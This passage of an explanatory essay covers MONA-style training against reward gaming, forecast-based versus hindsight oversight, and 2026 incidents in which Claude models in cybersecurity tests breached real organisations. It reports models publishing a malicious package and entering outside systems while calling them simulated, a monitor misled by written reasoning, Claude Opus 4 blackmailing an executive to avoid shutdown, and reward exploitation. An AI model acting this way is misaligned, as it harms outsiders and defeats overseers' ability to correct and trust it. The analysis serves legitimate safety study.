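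Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". If r_i is the reward for step i and γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before it, the two methods train the system to maximise different quantities:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: r_i + γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + …
- MONA: r_i + A_i

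A_i is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the step leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but only through her foresight. If she sees no use for the early step in the example, it gets no reward, even if she doesn't recognise it as part of a trick.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings designed to make such tricks possible. Systems given ordinary training learned to use them in all three, while systems trained with MONA did not. In a programming task, the MONA-trained system scored worse on the training measure but wrote better programs. The overseer's estimates didn't have to be perfect. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that training on scores for individual steps is safe if the highest-scoring step is always one that leads to the best final outcome. The scores can otherwise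 be wrong, but if a worse step scores highest, the system will learn to take it.

The overseer's estimate also depends on what she expects the system to do next. She may approve a bold first step only because she thinks the system can manage the second. Dandekar (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found in a study that people's beliefs about a system's abilities affect which behaviour they prefer. In simulations, it was often a mistake for raters to assume the system would act perfectly.

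MONA doesn't prevent deception that takes only one step. An assistant that hides an installation error would still get a good rating from an overseer who sees only the log. MONA also loses good plans that the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played in a Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer scoring the moves by foresight would have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and see it as preparation for much more capable ones.

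The MONA paper describes several ways for an overseer to approve an AI's steps. The most restrictive is to approve only steps that fit her own plan. She could also approve any step whose use she can see, which the researchers expect will often be the right choice, or ask a better-informed forecaster. She could go further and use simulated results or even real ones, though using real results would turn MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers based approval on the results of letting a fixed copy of the system finish the task, the system's tricks for gaming its reward returned.

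Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied approval from an imperfect overseer in the simplest of the three settings. In the published data, the system exploited a flaw in the reward in 91.5 percent of attempts after ordinary training. After MONA with ideal approval, it never exploited the flaw and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. When approval came from a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, Heath also found no exploitation, but the system did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath's experiment was a small pilot with far less training than the original, which may explain much of the difference.

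Farquhar and colleagues discuss the hindsight method of Liang and colleagues and recommend foresight instead for future systems. But the two methods address different dangers. A system can gain by changing what the rater expects if ratings rely on forecasts, as the shopping chatbot did, or by changing the results she sees if they rely on results. So hindsight makes more sense when a system can easily mislead people but can't interfere with the evidence they see later, and foresight when the opposite is true.

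### An unusual plan under each scheme

Suppose an AI system has to move a company's customer records to a new server. The usual plan is worth 5. The AI proposes a faster plan, which is worth 8 if the AI is right about how the server works and −10 if it is wrong, because some records would be lost. The AI is 99 percent sure it is right. The evaluator thinks the chance is two thirds, so given her information the faster plan is worth (2/3) × 8 + (1/3) × (−10) = 2. The table shows which plan each scheme would reward if the simulator shares the AI's beliefs about the server.

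| The facts | Evaluator's forecast | Hindsight from the AI's own simulation | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | Usual plan | Faster plan | Faster plan |
| The AI is wrong and the loss shows | Usual plan | Faster plan | Usual plan |
| The AI is wrong and nobody notices the loss | Usual plan | Faster plan | Faster plan |

With this simulator, hindsight combines the evaluator's values with the AI's beliefs. The AI gains nothing by misleading her, but if it is honestly mistaken about the server, the simulation will repeat the mistake and show her all the records arriving safely. This problem hardly arose in Liang and colleagues' shops, because the important facts were in a table of product features. A simulator with its own accurate information about the server would reward the right plan in every row.

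Training an AI on measured outcomes rewards the right plan whenever the measurement detects the lost records. But the AI has to try the faster plan to learn that it fails, which is fine on a test server but harmful on the real one. If nobody notices that records are missing, training rewards the AI for the plan that lost them.

Relying on the evaluator's forecast loses 3 points when the AI is right and gains 15 when the AI is wrong, so it raises the average score if plans like this one work less than five times in six. If they worked nine times in ten, the faster plan would average 6.2 points, and relying on her forecast would lose an average of 1.2 points each time. The AI could explain how the server works, as the robot explained the rubble to its commander, and the evaluator would approve the plan once she thought its chance of working was above five in six. But training would then reward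 any explanation that convinced her, true or not.

### Checking forecasts against results

Even experts can overrate AI plans. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out research ideas written by either a language model or human experts. Once reviewers saw the results, their ratings of the model's ideas fell significantly more than their ratings of the human ideas. According to figures in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the model's ideas first scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterward, the scores were 4.13 and 4.78, a difference that was not statistically significant.

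Training can make such errors worse, because a system learns to produce the kinds of plan that the evaluator overrates. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to propose changes to how developers build other language models. They estimated that testing every proposal would have cost over $16 million, so they used a second model to forecast the results from records of 100 real experiments. Early in the first model's training, the second model picked the better of two proposals 72 percent of the time, but by the end it did so only 37 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. It had predicted that one harmful change would help, and among proposals for the type of model concerned, the share using that change rose from 30 to 79 percent.

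In another version, the researchers regularly tested some of the highest-rated proposals and gave the forecaster the results. The forecaster's accuracy stayed between 61 and 69 percent, and the share of proposals using the harmful change fell to 8 percent. Testing the top-rated proposals also led to better proposals than testing a random selection, with an average improvement of 17.06 compared with 10.84 on the researchers' scale.

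This method tests the plans the evaluator likes best, so it helps more if she is too optimistic than if she is too cautious. The evaluator of the server plan rates the faster method at 2 and the usual one at 5, so if she tests only the one she rates higher, she will never find out whether the AI was right.

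## AI agents that entered real systems during tests

The AI that proposed the faster server plan knew that the company's records were real, but an AI agent in a safety test often can't be sure whether its surroundings are real. In 2026, several agents attacked real organisations while writing that they were in a simulation or an exercise.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three such incidents. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs of its Claude models and found six in which a model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic's longer assessment, published in September, added a fourth incident and withdrew part of the July account.

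### What the models had been told

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a secret piece of information, the flag. The prompts described the exercises as a simulation without internet access and did not specify which systems were off limits. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. By Anthropic's account, the models left the test environment through this existing connection, although Fortune (2026) reported that they "broke out".

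The models' written reasoning shows that they took different things to be real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It wrote that the website and its users were real, but treated the company as part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. It wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that this internet was simulated.
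- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, concluded that it was a replica and broke into another organisation's system. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in the incident added in September, took an outsider's machine to be part of the exercise. It tried eight times in all to abandon the task.

Anthropic has not named the organisations. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript but not the others, so outsiders can't check most of what the models wrote. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to investigate with access to transcripts and staff. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is also from METR, but it is based solely on the company's risk report.

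### Whether the plans were rational

Whether a model's plan was rational depends on whether one judges it by the agent's information or the evaluator's. This question is easy to confuse with the separate questions of whether the model had an acceptable disposition and whether the test was badly set up.

| Information | Mythos 5 publishes the package | Opus 4.7 enters the company's system |
|---|---|---|
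| What the model said it believed | Sensible, because the registry is simulated | Sensible, because the company is taking part |
| The evidence the model had | Reckless, because there were many signs that the registry was real | Reckless, because a similar name and a working connection do not show permission |
| What the test designers believed at the time | Harmless, because the model can't reach anything real | Harmless, for the same reason |
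| The facts | Harmful to outsiders | Harmful to outsiders, and the flag is not there |

The designers had worse information than the models on the point that mattered most, which was whether the models had internet access. The designers told the models they had none because they believed it, but the models then saw signs that they did, which the designers had not looked at. However, only the designers knew that no real company had agreed to take part.

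The verdict in the first row depends on Mythos 5 having been certain that the target wasn't real, and its answers suggest it wasn't certain. When investigators replayed part of the transcript and asked how likely it was that the target was real, the model answered 5 percent. They pointed out that it had written that it would not take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. It called the 5 percent a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent at most.

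Suppose that capturing the flag is worth +1, attacking real outsiders is worth −100 and stopping is worth 0. With a 5 percent chance that the target is real, the plan is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−100) = −4.05. It is better than stopping only if the chance is below 1 in 101. The plan was therefore irrational given the model's own first estimate and its stated concern for outsiders. A model that gave outsiders no weight could have followed the same plan rationally, but the problem would then be its values.

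The same calculation makes the evidence version stricter than it may seem, because checking could be worthwhile even if the evidence didn't show that the internet was probably real. In July, Anthropic called the models' belief in a simulation arguably reasonable, partly because cybersecurity exercises often include realistic details. The September assessment concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. When separate copies of the model saw each result of its actions in isolation, they classified 79 percent as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted about 1 percent that way. Some of this gap is legitimate, since the prompt was also evidence and the copies lacked the earlier context. But even a 1 percent chance of harming outsiders would have made checking worthwhile, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet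 was real.

Opus 4.7's plan also fails Foley's test of what the agent would think on reflection. The model said in 75 percent of replays that it had authorisation, but when asked who had given it and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission. Pointed questions can prompt concessions, and Anthropic found that wording affected the replies, but the model had no good answer to these questions.

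### A false belief or bad aims

A model that cares about outsiders may attack a real company because it thinks the company is simulated. A model that doesn't care may attack knowing that it is real. Bayes' rule shows how an observer should weigh the two explanations:

new odds = old odds × P(what the model did | false belief, acceptable aims) / P(what the model did | true belief, bad aims)

Suppose an investigator starts with even odds between the two explanations, and either kind of model would publish the package 90 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the odds stay even and the attack doesn't help her choose between them.

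An evaluator who starts with even odds between a mistaken model and an indifferent one then reads "this is a simulation" in the model's reasoning. How much this should change the odds depends on how often a model would write it without believing it. If a mistaken model would write it 90 percent of the time and an indifferent one 10 percent, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of a mistake. If the indifferent model would write it 60 percent of the time, perhaps as an excuse, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. If both would write it equally often, the odds stay even.

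Conduct can reveal beliefs when different beliefs lead to different actions. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, showed 100 people a game in which a player collects keys to reach one of four gems. The player knows what is in some closed boxes, but the observers do not. If the player needs a blue key and walks past a box, she probably doesn't believe there is a blue key in it. A computer model of the observers weighed every combination of goal and belief by how well it predicted the player's moves:

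P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(belief) × P(actions | goal, belief)

Its ratings of statements about the player's beliefs correlated 0.92 with people's ratings. A simpler version, which assumed that players always move closer to their gem and ignored detours for keys, reached 0.19 at best.

Inferring a goal is easier in the game than in an investigation of Mythos 5, because the game has only four possible goals and the player knows everything and plans fairly well. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) relaxes the assumption about planning. It models agents who plan a limited way ahead, act and then plan again, so an observer can infer a goal even from a plan that fails.

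Ignoring an agent's limits can make a mistake look like a motive. The forum post *Goal-directedness* describes a wasp caught in a sugar-water trap. "It wanted to be in the trap" predicts where the wasp ends up better than "it wanted sugar" does, unless the sugar explanation also includes what the wasp failed to understand. Similarly, a wish to harm strangers would predict the malicious package, but so would a wish for the flag combined with a false belief or indifference to harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did, which counts against malice but leaves indifference as a serious possibility.

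### Changing what the model sees

An investigator can tell whether an agent was indifferent or held a mistaken belief by changing the evidence it sees and checking whether it behaves differently. Anthropic did this by restarting the models partway through the transcripts, with some of the information edited.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. But it went ahead in about 45 percent of replays whether the added signs pointed to a real internet or a simulated one, or no signs were added. This is what one would expect if its belief made little difference to its plan.

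When a stronger edit added an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Neither indifference nor care explains this well, because a wholly indifferent model would have carried on and a careful one would have stopped at the earlier signs. Mythos 5 behaved more like a model that stops only when it is nearly certain of harm, although by its professed values it should have gone ahead only if it was nearly certain that doing so was safe.

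Whether Opus 4.7 acted against the real company depended more on permission than on evidence that the company was real. It acted in about 69 percent of unedited replays and about 67 percent of those with such evidence added. A notice forbidding access lowered this to about 23 percent, and in nearly all of those cases it only read pages or data. An explicit instruction from the operator stopped it completely.

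These replays help in judging whether the models' dispositions were acceptable, which depends on what the models would do in similar situations as well as what they did once. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model had decided to stop. But when investigators replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so its original decision may have been luck. A small chance of stopping at each step could still add up over a long run, but only if the model's decisions are fairly independent, and Anthropic doesn't know whether they are.

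The replays also have a weakness, because each started from a transcript already full of the model's earlier actions, which may have encouraged it to continue. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90 percent of replays when a reminder of the limits of its task was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier. The tendency to continue what it was doing is part of the model's disposition, but a model starting afresh might have made a better plan.

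### When a model thinks it is in a test

Models sometimes correctly say that they are being tested. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The researchers told Claude to consider whether the scenario was real. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said the scenario was a test.

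Simulated versions of the 2026 incidents showed the opposite pattern. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, each time after describing the situation as at least partly fake. In 76 percent of these harmful runs it treated everything as simulated. In the rest it treated the infrastructure as real but the people or organisations it encountered as bots or actors. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took such actions in 31 and 33 percent of runs respectively, and only when they described the environment as simulated.

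A model that thinks it is in a test may behave better because it expects someone to grade its conduct, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Neither comparison shows that the belief caused the conduct, because the researchers sorted runs by what the models wrote. A model already inclined towards a harmful act might be more likely to write that the act is harmless. In the 2026 simulations, the models were also right that the environment was fake, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

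A model can also suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, the report published with the model, reports significant rates of awareness of being evaluated. It also reports that analyses of the model's internal activity indicate that Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. According to the software vendor remio, the April card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reported internal signs of test awareness in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, even where the model had written nothing about it.

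The Mythos 5 incident gives similar reasons to doubt the model's written reasoning. The model referred explicitly to a simulated environment in 234 actions. A tool that translates internal activity into words produced a "this is real" signal for 44 of them. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such tools can produce false descriptions. The model also admitted possible harm in 27 percent of answers when told that its answer was a private note its operators would not read, compared with 13 percent otherwise. In the Bayesian example, both findings should raise the investigator's estimate of how often the model would write "this is a simulation" without fully believing it.

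In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". An automated monitor also relied too much on what a model wrote. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the written reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. But removing the reasoning would not always help. The monitor caught the internal research model's attack only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it.

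### A test with no way to succeed

The tests were badly set up, whatever the models believed. The prompts contained a false statement and set no limits on where to search, and nobody was watching closely enough to notice the open connection. In the internal research model's exercise, the environment automatically shut down the target before the model had finished. In the January exercise, the model accidentally made its own target unreachable, and the command for abandoning the task did not work.

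These faults explain some of the conduct. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's exercise, adding an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. An evaluator who had seen only the original run might have concluded that the model was determined to attack something, when it had lacked a permitted way to stop.

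The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. That explains how the models reached outsiders, but not why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than newer models in the simulated exercises. Anthropic could not find a single cause. One possible cause is that models learn to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulations. Mythos 5's training also omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, which Anthropic now considers a mistake.
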